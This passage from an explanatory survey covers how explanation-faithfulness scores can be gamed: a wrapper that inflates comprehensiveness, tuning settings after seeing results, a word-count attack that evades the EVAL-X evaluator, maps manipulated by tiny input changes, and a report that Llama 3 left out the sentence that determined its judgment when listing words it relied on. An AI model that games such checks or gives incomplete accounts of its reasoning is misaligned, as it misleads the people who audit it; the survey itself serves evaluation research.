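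The highlight is supposed to explain how the model handled the whole review, and the wrapper sends whole reviews through the same classifier as before. Since neither the computation nor the highlight has changed, the highlight is as faithful to that computation as it was before. The wrapped model's confidence does collapse when the highlighted words are removed, but this only shows how the model handles fragments of reviews. If the score rises from 0.18 to 0.89 while faithfulness stays the same, the score must also depend on something other than faithfulness.

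Training the model on altered inputs, the remedy for off-distribution inputs, doesn't rule this out when the model's owner is dishonest. Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of removal and the model was trained on the altered inputs used to measure those effects. A wrapped model arguably meets both conditions, because its detector was trained on those same inputs.

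### Choosing the settings after seeing the scores

An evaluator can get a result similar to the wrapper's through choices that look routine rather than dishonest. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) collects common settings for the deletion score: three sizes for the group of pixels removed at each step, three ways to replace those pixels (two kinds of random noise, and blurring), and the option of rescaling the attributions first. These make 18 combinations, each easy to justify by citing earlier papers.

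They compared the plain gradient with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from sampled subsets of features, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. Lower scores are better. On MNIST digits, with uniform noise as the replacement, the gradient scored best at 20.23, against 23.94 for KernelSHAP and 25.19 for LRP. With blurring instead, LRP scored best at 19.31, against 22.96 for the gradient and 24.87 for KernelSHAP.

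Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched the 18 combinations for settings that favoured one chosen method over the other two. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three win:

| Method | Standard settings | Chosen to favour LRP | Chosen to favour the gradient | Chosen to favour KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | **21.31** | **43.53** | 25.86 | 26.42 |
| Gradient | 23.28 | 47.42 | **19.61** | 19.95 |
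| KernelSHAP | 22.06 | 45.30 | 19.99 | **19.55** |

Only comparisons within a column mean much. The areas are far above 1, so they apparently aren't divided by the number of steps. Removing more pixels at a time would therefore lower them automatically. This may explain part of the improvement when the researchers tuned the settings for one method alone, which cut LRP's score on MNIST from 25.20 to 7.86.

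The search didn't always succeed. On ImageNet, the gradient still ranked first no matter which method the researchers tried to favour, although its lead over KernelSHAP shrank from 3.79 to 0.45.

Some of this freedom would exist even if the settings had no systematic effect. If three methods are equally good and the winner under each setting is random, the chance that a given method wins under at least one of 18 settings is $1 - (2/3)^{18}$, or 0.999. Real settings overlap in their effects, so the true chance is lower, but even three independent settings would give 0.70.

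The proposed remedy is to rank the methods under every setting and average the ranks. Across four image datasets, LRP had an average rank of 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41, where lower is better. LRP and KernelSHAP are practically tied because the ranks varied so much between settings. On ImageNet, the gradient had the worst average rank, even though it came first under the standard settings. Averaging requires running the evaluation 18 times, and whoever chooses the settings can still bias the result.

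### Choosing among measures that disagree

An evaluator who doesn't change the settings can still choose which score to report. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested how much this choice matters on one network, which classified 86% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They compared four attribution methods, with an edge detector as a control, using three measures. Two were versions of AOPC, which remove either the most relevant pixels first (a high score is good) or the least relevant first (a low score is good). The third removes pixels one at a time and correlates each pixel's attribution with the resulting change in output.

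When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient-times-input ranked highest with the average colour as the replacement, and SHAP ranked highest with random colours. Removing the least relevant pixels first roughly reversed the ranking, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a method related to LRP, doing best and gradient-times-input coming last. If an edge detector can score best on a measure, that measure is a poor guide to what the network used. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that edge maps benefit because they give low scores to large patches of plain colour, which can be replaced with the average colour without removing much that the network needs.

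They also measured how well the scores agreed from image to image. Across all 10,000 test images, the correlation between a method's two AOPC scores was 0.77 for SHAP, 0.53 for gradient-times-input and 0.28 for the gradient. A good map should have one high score and one low score, so these positive correlations mean the two scores tend to disagree. The images where SHAP's map looks best on one score tend to be those where it looks worst on the other. This may be due more to the images than the maps, since confidence in some images probably falls quickly whichever pixels are removed. The single-pixel measure had little or no correlation with AOPC when the most relevant pixels were removed first, ranging from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the gradient.

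Even one measure on its own ranked the methods differently on different images. Tomsett and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between the rankings on different images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in the experiment was 0.48. Without the edge detector, whose place in the ranking was more predictable, the highest was 0.37. A method that wins on average may therefore be a bad choice for the image in front of the user. Tomsett and colleagues offer these results as an illustration of what can happen, because they tested only one model.

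Comprehensiveness and sufficiency would sometimes disagree even if both were measured perfectly. For example, a classifier might add 0.4 to its confidence if a text contains "great" or "superb", and 0.6 if it contains both "not" and "bad". A text with all four words gets a confidence of 1. Highlighting "bad" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 1, while highlighting "great" gives 0 and 0.6. "Bad" is therefore the better explanation by comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and "great" is the better one by sufficiency, where lower is better.

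Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the same kind of reversal can occur between either of these scores and a third, infidelity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $I$ is a random change to the input. Infidelity is low when the attributions add up to the change in output that $I$ causes, but the evaluator must choose which changes to try. In the four-word text, the Shapley values are 0.2 each for "great" and "superb" and 0.3 each for "not" and "bad". The leave-one-out scores are 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.6. If $I$ deletes one word at random, infidelity is 0 for leave-one-out and 0.065 for the Shapley values. If $I$ deletes the whole text, infidelity is 0.04 for leave-one-out, whose scores add up to 1.2, and 0 for the Shapley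 values.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" does not specify what an explanation claims, which comparisons test the claim, or how to combine the results. They want evaluators to justify these choices by the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, giving the principal reasons for the refusal. They examine a bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons with a form of Shapley value. They find that the legal setting supports some choices in the procedure but leaves others open, so knowing the purpose narrows the choice of measure but does not always settle it.

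### Optimising the highlight for the score

If a removal score defines a good highlight, it makes sense to search directly for the highlight with the best score. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses beam search to do this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Even the simplest version, which follows one partial ranking at a time, scored better than LIME and ran more than ten times faster. The paper argues that anyone who accepts the two scores as measures of quality has no reason to use another method.

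Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, apply the idea to insertion and deletion curves. They leave the image classifier unchanged and train a second network, Ra-NEM, to rank the pixels. At each training step, they draw a random number $k$, keep the top $k$ pixels, fill the rest with zeros, blur or noise, and adjust Ra-NEM to raise the classifier's probability for the class it originally predicted. Because the area under an insertion curve is the average of this probability over all values of $k$, training on random values approximates maximising the area.

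Their score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better. Averaged over four classifiers, Ra-NEM scored 0.494 and RISE 0.422. The results for each classifier were less uniform:

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt, an earlier masking network) |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.456 (integrated gradients) |
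| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM ranked fifth on VGG16 and first on the other three networks, so training for the score didn't guarantee the top rank. It takes about 0.004 seconds, compared with nearly 13 for RISE.

One concern is that Ra-NEM trained with the same zeros and blur that the test uses. Møller and colleagues partly address this with a version trained only with noise, which still scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, ahead of every other method. Ra-NEM also did well on measures it wasn't trained for. On ResNet-50, deleting 16.8% of the image in Ra-NEM's order was enough to change the predicted class, compared with 24.2% for RISE. But that measure is also a removal test, so it would probably share any fault in the training target. Ra-NEM's maps also changed when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, but random noise would pass that check too.

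Unlike the wrapper, this kind of optimisation leaves the model unchanged and produces different highlights, which may well be better. But the search can also find flukes. Suppose a classifier is 0.97 confident in a whole review and outputs 0.99 for the single word "Overall", because it was never trained on one-word texts. A search for the best one-word sufficiency could choose "Overall", with a score of −0.02, even if deleting the word from the review did not change the output. A good score is therefore weak evidence for a method that was optimised for it. A test with a planted shortcut, where the right answer is known, would be more convincing.

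### Whether the scores can still diagnose a model

Hsia and colleagues, who also gamed a second set of scores called EVAL-X, conclude that such metrics are unfit to serve as benchmarks. They accept that no metric is perfect, but they think pursuing a benchmark should produce something of value, as the effort to reduce errors on ImageNet produced advances in computer vision. Pursuing comprehensiveness can instead produce a case detector, which doesn't explain anything.

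A defender of the scores could reply that this shows only what someone determined to game them can do. If a bank trained its loan model before anyone thought of measuring comprehensiveness, the model has no case detector, and a low score could still be a sign that the highlight misses what the model relies on. I find the reply persuasive for that narrow use. For example, DeYoung and colleagues exposed attention's weak results on FEVER by comparing it with random highlights, and no one had tried to game that test.

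The reply doesn't show that the scores are reliable in general. Tomsett and colleagues hadn't tuned their network to any measure, and an edge detector still came out ahead on one of them. Using an untuned model prevents deliberate inflation, but the problems of replacement values, redundant words and conflicting measures remain. The scores are most useful for comparing highlights of the same size on one fixed model, with random highlights as a control.

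The case against a public benchmark is strongest when competitors submit both the model and its highlights, because the wrapper requires control of the model. Organisers could instead supply a frozen model and accept only highlights. Competitors could still optimise their highlights for the score, but they couldn't change how the model responds to fragments. If competitors must supply the model, organisers can at least check its raw confidences. On film reviews, the wrapper cut average confidence on the remainder from 61–82% to below 2% for the three attribution methods. A more careful competitor could choose less extreme values, so normal-looking confidences wouldn't rule out manipulation.

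### What to fix and publish in advance

An evaluator should settle the following before computing any scores, and publish them with a date:

- the exact version of the model, who trained it, and whether they knew which score it would face
- the purpose of the explanation and the measure that follows from it, including its formula and whether high or low is good
- the highlight sizes, such as the 5, 10, 20 and 50% over which Hase and colleagues average
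- the replacement value, which Picard and colleagues showed can change the ranking, along with the order of removal and the number of features removed at each step
- any rescaling of the attributions, and for scores that keep tokens at random, the share of text retained, which Huang and Chan hold equal across methods
- the test inputs, the random controls, and the difference that will count as a win

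Where several settings are equally defensible, the evaluator should list them all beforehand and publish every result, including those that favour a rival. The report should show the spread across inputs as well as the average, since an average can hide the image-by-image reversals that Tomsett and colleagues found. They also advise developers of attribution methods to use several measures. For the attributions themselves, Sarpong and Commey propose that studies use a ten-item checklist to state their assumptions, such as the baseline and how they perturb features. Developers of a new method should also disclose which scores they used to train or tune it, and hold back at least one different kind of test until development is finished.

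## Highlights that give away the answer

Publishing the settings in advance doesn't guard against encoding, in which the choice of what to highlight reveals the label. Hsia and colleagues describe the simplest case, a method that highlights a full stop whenever the prediction is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. Anyone who knows the code can recover the prediction but learns nothing about why the classifier made it, as with the worthless highlight on a review's opening words.

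The original classifier would probably do badly on a lone full stop, so this highlight would fail a sufficiency test. Encoding is harder to detect when the classifier has also learned the code. This can happen in designs like that of Lei and colleagues, where one network selects words and another predicts from them.

### Why jointly trained networks learn a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied two such methods, L2X and INVASE. In both, a selector chooses a set $s$ of features for each input $x$, and a predictor guesses the label $y$ from the masked input $m(x, s)$. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the average of

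$$\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda R(s)$$

where $R(s)$ is a penalty that grows with the number of selected features. (L2X sets a fixed limit instead.) The objective rewards accurate predictions from few features, but doesn't require the features themselves to be informative.

Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. The selector can compute the class from the whole input, then mark feature 1 for the first class, feature 2 for the second, and so on. The predictor can determine the class from the position of the unmasked feature alone. Selecting two or more features for the information they contain incurs a larger penalty and predicts no better. The selector can also encode the answer when labels are noisy, because $D$ features have $2^D$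 subsets, enough to represent degrees of confidence as well as classes.

L2X's highlights gave away the answer on the MNIST digits. Its predictor classified 96.0% of the images correctly even when limited to one pixel per image.

Joint training also tends to omit features that determine which other features matter. In one of their examples, a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. Heart imaging is informative when a patient's level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, and a chest X-ray is more useful when the level is normal. The selector can read the troponin level and highlight the appropriate image. The predictor can then infer the level from the choice of image, so the highlight never needs to include troponin, even though troponin matters for every patient.

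### Testing the highlight with a separate evaluator

A predictor that has never seen the selector's choices can't have learned its code. The test that Jethani and colleagues built on this idea, EVAL-X, works as follows:

1. Take the training inputs with their true labels, and mask each feature with probability one half.
2. Train a new model, the evaluator, to predict the label from the features that remain. The masking is random, so the pattern of gaps contains no information about the label.
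3. Run the explanation method on test inputs and mask everything outside the highlight.
4. Measure the evaluator's accuracy on these highlights. A sharp fall from the accuracy of the method's own predictor suggests encoding.

ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, lacks this protection because its new networks train on the method's own masks and can learn the code from them.

On MNIST, a network that saw the whole image was 97.8% accurate. The methods that predict from highlights compare as follows:

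| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X as a remedy. It trains the predictor on random masks, like the evaluator, and trains the selector to choose features that help this predictor. On chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under the evaluator, which is close to guessing because about half the patients had an enlarged heart. Two radiologists preferred REAL-X's highlights, giving them an average rank of 1.08 out of 4, but their preference is evidence only that the highlights are plausible.

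The evaluator also has an off-distribution problem. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so masking each with probability one half leaves 392 visible on average, with a standard deviation of 14. The evaluator therefore almost never trains on an image with only one visible pixel. Its 11.4% accuracy is still believable, since always answering "1", the most common digit in the test set, would do about as well. For short highlights in long reviews, though, it would be safer to vary the share of hidden words during training, as Hase and colleagues do.

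### Defeating the evaluator with word counts

Hsia and colleagues found a way past EVAL-X that needs only the predicted label and word frequencies in the training data. For each token $T$ in a review that the classifier has labelled $\hat y$, they compute

$$\frac{P(T \mid \hat y)}{P(T \mid \text{other labels})}$$

and highlight the $k$ tokens with the highest ratios. If "superb" occurs in 4% of positive reviews and 0.5% of negative ones, its ratio is 8 when the prediction is positive and 1/8 when it is negative. The attack never checks which words influenced the classifier. Two classifiers that agree on every label would get identical highlights, even if one relied on "superb" and the other on a star rating in the text.

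On film reviews, the classifier's accuracy was 92.5%. The evaluator's accuracy on the highlights was:

| Tokens highlighted | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

Hsia and colleagues count a drop of 10% as sharp, and by that threshold EVAL-X detects the attack at one and five tokens but misses it at ten or more. The ten-token result is close to the threshold and varied by about 5 percentage points across five evaluators, so some of them probably did detect the attack. With 100 tokens there is almost no drop.

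An attacker with access to the evaluator can search each review for one token that makes the evaluator output the predicted label. An attacker without access can train imitations, because the recipe is public and the training data are the same. Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations and chose the highlights by their vote. With 100 tokens, the real evaluator was 91.0% accurate on these highlights. With a single token, the vote did better than the word counts, at 84.0% against 61.5%. With ten tokens it did worse, at 80.0%, which the 10% rule would flag.

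It isn't clear that the word-count attack should have the same name as the full stop and comma. "Superb" is evidence that a review is positive, so an evaluator that predicts "positive" from it is working correctly. Hsia and colleagues call the highlight encoded because it depends on the classifier only through the predicted label. That definition is about how the highlight was made, whereas EVAL-X measures what the highlighted words predict.

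### Methods that explain a chosen class

A method can also reveal the label without being trained to. LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients all explain one class at a time, so someone has to choose the class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) show in *Don't be fooled* that the highlight can reveal this choice.

Suppose a review contains "great" and "dull", and reviews with both words are positive half the time. A reader who sees only "great" would put the chance of a positive label at 0.8, and one who sees only "dull" would put it at 0.2. A method that explains the true label highlights "great" if the review is positive and "dull" if it is negative. An evaluator who sees only the highlight then gives the true label a probability of 0.8 every time, although the whole review justifies only 0.5. The highlight seems to predict better than the full review because the method leaves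 out the evidence against the true label. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a patient's discharge summary implies a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but the chance appears to be 80% if the highlight drops "denies" from "denies chest pain".

They looked for this effect in electrocardiograms, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. They gave seven methods the true labels, and on all three datasets many of the highlights outperformed the full input. An evaluator that works better on short inputs could produce the same pattern. To estimate that error, they used methods that ignore the true label, whose highlights provably can't beat the full input on average. Those highlights outperformed the full input only slightly, so leakage probably explains most of the larger gains from the seven methods.

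Explaining the predicted label instead removes the advantage on average, because the prediction contains no information beyond what is in the input. But the highlights can still make individual predictions look too certain. In another of their examples, a model gives a patient a 52% chance of dying, and a busy clinician reads only the highlighted parts of the notes. The highlights may leave out the evidence for survival, so death looks more likely than the model estimated.

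Their alternative prefers highlights that preserve the probabilities of all the classes. It measures the loss from keeping only the features in $S$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_S)}$$

which is zero when the highlight leads to the same probabilities as the full input. For the mixed review, highlighting either word alone costs 0.22 and highlighting both costs nothing. In practice the advantage was uneven. When the other methods explained the predicted class, those based on this idea did better on average for electrocardiograms and retinal photographs, but LIME and a variant of SHAP did best on discharge summaries. Jethani and colleagues also accept that class-specific explanations are useful when the class is the same for every input, as when a chemist wants to know which parts of molecules make them stop bacteria growing.

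### Label information in ordinary maps

Rong and colleagues had shown that the outline of the pixels removed from an image can reveal its class. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, looked for a similar effect in the order of the scores. They built small datasets from the logical operations AND, OR and XOR, added inputs that never affect the answer, and trained networks on them. They then applied 12 attribution methods, including integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM, masked the low-scoring inputs and retrained. They conclude that the order of the scores can contain information about the class.

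This can happen without any code. Suppose a model outputs 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 and outputs 0 otherwise, so $x_3$ has no effect. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, leave-one-out gives each of them a score of 1 and gives $x_3$ a score of 0. For all other values, every score is 0. So someone who sees which inputs outrank $x_3$, but not the input values, can tell the output.

This highlight is harmless because the values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ already determine the output. Label information in a mask therefore counts against a method only if the choice of features reveals something that their values do not.

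### A formal definition

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this condition into a definition. Let $v$ be a set of features, $x_v$ their values, and $E_v$ an indicator that equals 1 when the method highlights exactly that set. A method encodes if, for some highlights that occur with positive probability,

$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\; E_v = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v = a)$$

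The right-hand side is the probability of the label given the values alone. The left-hand side also conditions on the fact that the method highlighted them. The two can differ only if the values don't fully determine whether the method would highlight them, and if knowing that it did changes the probability of the label.

Suppose every review contains a full stop, and a method highlights it only when the classifier predicts a positive label. Knowing that a review contains a full stop leaves the chance of a positive label at, say, 0.5. If the classifier is always right, knowing that the full stop is highlighted raises the chance to 1, so the method encodes. A method that always highlights the first ten words does not encode, because it selects the same positions for every review. Its highlights may well be useless, but they add no information about the label beyond what the highlighted words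 convey.

The definition also covers less obvious cases. Puli and colleagues give the example of the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A method can use "not great" to predict that the review is negative, then highlight "terrible" because that word is more often a sign of a negative review. They call this prediction-based encoding and credit the idea to Hsia and colleagues. They call the troponin example marginal encoding, in which the highlight omits the feature that determined which others to show. They also construct a model in which highlighting the input with the most attention encodes in this way, so a method can do it without joint training.

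### Which scores detect encoding

Puli and colleagues distinguish two levels of protection. A score weakly detects encoding if no encoding method can achieve the best possible value. It strongly detects encoding if every non-encoding method scores higher than every encoding method.

They show the difference with three inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label copies $x_1$ if $x_3 = 1$ and $x_2$ if $x_3 = 0$, in each case with probability 0.9. An encoding method reads $x_3$ and highlights only the input that the label copies. The table compares its score with those of three methods that don't encode. Here, EVAL-X is the average logarithm of the probability that an ideal evaluator assigns to the true label, so values nearer 0 are better.

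| Highlight | EVAL-X | Information from the choice | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ and the copied input | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| The copied input only | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always $x_1$ | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always $x_3$ | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X gives its best score to the complete highlight, and Puli and colleagues prove that it never gives its best score to an encoding method. But if the highlight may contain only one input, as when someone wants a short explanation, the encoding method scores highest among the methods that meet this limit. EVAL-X is therefore a weak detector. ROAR is not even a weak detector, because it gives the encoding method a perfect score: once the copied input is removed, the other two inputs contain no information about the label. The same holds for FRESH, which Puli and colleagues treat as a version of ROAR that deletes features instead of masking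 them.

The last two columns come from their own score, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v = a)\bigr]$$

The expectation is the average mutual information between the choice of highlight and the label, given the highlighted values. It is 0 exactly when the method doesn't encode. They estimate it by training a classifier to predict from the highlighted values whether the method would choose that highlight, once with the label and once without. If the label improves the prediction, the choice contains information about the label that the highlighted values don't. The table uses their weight, $\alpha = 20$.

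The STRIPE-X score also has a natural threshold. With two equally common labels, guessing without any input gives an average logarithm of $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$, and a method that doesn't encode can't score lower if the models are accurate. A score below $-0.69$ is therefore a sign of encoding.

Puli and colleagues then tested the scores on images made of four patches. A colour determines which of two animal pictures supplies the cat or dog label. Higher is better in every column.

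| Method | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the right picture | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the same picture | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Code based on position | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Prediction-based encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Marginal encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

EVAL-X correctly ranks the position code last, but it ranks the other two encoding methods above the method that always shows the same picture. STRIPE-X ranks all three encoding methods below the methods that don't encode.

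That success depends on the weight. The penalty for marginal encoding is 0.46 at $\alpha = 20$. At $\alpha = 10$ it would be 0.23, and the score would be −0.64, above the threshold. Puli and colleagues chose 20 because it separated known cases of encoding from known cases without it. Their theorem guarantees that a large enough weight exists for any given pair of methods, but no single weight is large enough for every pair, since a method can encode by an arbitrarily small amount. Raising $\alpha$ also magnifies errors in the estimated penalty, which should be 0 for the method in the first row but was estimated at 0.04.

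STRIPE-X also detected that REAL-X can give away the answer through its choice of highlight. When Puli and colleagues restricted REAL-X to one patch, it chose the same patch as the marginal encoder on every image and left out the colour. Training the predictor on random masks stops it from learning a code, but a selector that can show only one feature still does best by using the colour to choose what to show, without showing the colour itself.

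They found similar behaviour in Llama 3 when they asked it to judge short reviews and select every word it had relied on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, the model selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

### Whether the word-count attack would be caught

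The poor score for prediction-based encoding suggests that STRIPE-X would catch the attack by Hsia and colleagues. However, the image test selects only a single patch, and the length of the highlight matters.

Suppose 80% of reviews containing "superb" are positive, and the classifier is right 92.5% of the time whichever label it predicts. If no other word has a higher ratio, the attack highlights "superb" whenever the prediction is positive. Seeing the word highlighted raises the chance of a positive label from 80% to 92.5%, so the method encodes information about the label in its choice of highlight. The mutual information is 0.23, and STRIPE-X is about −5.0, far below the threshold.

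With 100 highlighted words, the words alone might make a positive label 92% likely. The choice of which words to highlight adds only half a percentage point, the mutual information falls to about 0.012, and STRIPE-X is about −0.51, so the attack passes even with perfect estimates. Imperfect estimates give an attack another way to pass. Puli and colleagues give an example in which a badly trained evaluator responds to pure noise and a worthless highlight gets the best possible EVAL-X score. An attacker who searches for tokens that sway the evaluator is looking for such errors.

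A test for hidden messages can reasonably let the 100-word highlight pass, because those words do predict the label, but passing doesn't show that the highlight is faithful. Puli and colleagues note that one can replace the true labels with the model's outputs when the aim is to explain the model. The score then measures how well the highlighted words predict those outputs, but a word can predict an output without having influenced it. If the classifier relies on a planted token that the word counts rank low, the attack will leave that token out, and a test like that of Bastings and colleagues will reveal the omission.

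## Checking whether small input changes move the highlights

The highlights from the word-count attack are very stable. Changing "film" to "movie" in a review leaves almost all of them in place, as long as the prediction stays the same. Many genuine attribution methods are less stable, because an input change too small to see can rearrange their scores while barely changing the model's output.

### Why a highlight can move while the output doesn't

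A model with two inputs is enough to show the effect:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\sin(200x_2)$$

The gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and $2\cos(200x_2)$ for $x_2$. At $x_2 = 0$, the gradient for $x_2$ is 2, so $x_2$ is highlighted if only the top feature is shown. Raising $x_2$ by about 0.0079 reduces its gradient to 0 and moves the highlight to $x_1$, although the output changes by only 0.01.

The sine term is a low but steep ripple. With height $a$ and frequency $\omega$, it changes the output by at most $a$, but its slope reaches $a\omega$ (here 2), and that slope changes at a rate of up to $a\omega^2$ (here 400).

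Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Sarpong and Commey explain that the output of such a network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders. For example, one ReLU can compute the larger of two inputs, as $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. The output is 1.001 at both (1, 1.001) and (1.001, 1), but the gradient is (0, 1) at the first point and (1, 0) at the second.

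Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, describe the cause as curvature. The inputs that share one output value form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the gradient swings round within a short distance along the surface, the surface must bend sharply there. For the gradient scaled to length 1, written $n$, they prove that

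$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $p$ and $p_0$ are two inputs on the surface, $d$ is the distance between them along it, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature nearby. The second inequality applies to networks that use a smooth substitute for the ReLU. $\beta$ sets how closely the substitute follows the ReLU's kink, and $C$ depends on the network's weights.

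The bound can be loose. In the sine example, lowering $x_1$ by 0.01 while raising $x_2$ by 0.0079 keeps the output the same and turns the gradient by 63 degrees. That changes $n$ by 1.05, but the first inequality gives an upper bound of 5.3, even though two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2.

### Early demonstrations on trained networks

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network had classified correctly. They searched for changes of at most 8 to each pixel value, on a 0–255 scale, that moved the map's highlights but kept the predicted class. In one picture, the highlight moved from a truck to a cloud above it.

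As a control, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8. For each of the three methods, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels in a 224 × 224 image would share about 2%, so the maps kept some information, but random changes were enough to move most of the highlighted pixels.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the number of inputs. If a unit sums $d$ inputs with weights of $1/\sqrt{d}$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ can move the sum by $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. For a CIFAR-10 image it is about 55, and maps of those smaller images were indeed more stable. A single unit can't move a highlight, though, because it changes every feature's gradient by the same factor. The ranking of features changes only when several units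 change by different factors.

Dombrowski and colleagues showed that someone can also choose where the highlight goes. They altered 100 images for each of six attribution methods so that the map for one image, such as a dog, resembled the map for another, such as a cat. The network, VGG-16, gave every altered image the same classification as the original, and the median change in its output was about 0.001. These alterations are worst cases, found by a long search with full access to the network, and ordinary camera noise wouldn't produce them.

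Of the three methods that Ghorbani and colleagues tested, integrated gradients was the hardest to disturb. In the sine example, integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives $x_2$ a score of $0.01\sin(200x_2)$, which never exceeds 0.01. Removal-based scores can also be bounded. If a change of size $\epsilon$ can't move the output by more than $L\epsilon$, a leave-one-out score can't move by more than $2L\epsilon$, because it is the difference between two outputs. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derive bounds for this family of methods and find that attributions are more robust when the model is smoother. Even with such bounds, two words with scores of 0.301 and 0.300 can easily swap places at the edge of a highlight.

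### Smoothing and its cost

Since the bound grows with $\beta$, Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the explanation on a copy of the network in which a smooth function replaces each ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

The original network still makes the predictions. With $\beta = 1$, the model that outputs the larger of two inputs gives each input a score of about 0.5 at both (1, 1.001) and (1.001, 1), so the jump disappears. Dombrowski and colleagues found that $\beta$ values around 1 worked well and recovered the original map from a manipulated image. Someone who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly, but that map was much harder to change.

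SmoothGrad has a similar effect but usually needs 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. In the sine example, averaging over infinitely many noisy copies, with a noise standard deviation of 0.02, would shrink the score for $x_2$ from 2 to less than 0.001. With 50 copies, the estimate would still vary by about 0.2 from run to run.

Smoothing also makes the map less faithful to the original model, because the map now describes a different function. At (1, 3), $x_1$ has no effect on the larger-of-two model's output unless it rises by more than 2, but the smoothed version with $\beta = 1$ gives $x_1$ a score of 0.12.

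In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) show how different the smoothed network can be. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on ten ImageNet classes and searched for the small input change that most altered the gradient's direction, while penalizing changes to the output. Their sensitivity score ranges from 0, if the direction stays the same, to about 2, if it reverses.

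| Treatment | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth units put in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Smooth units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

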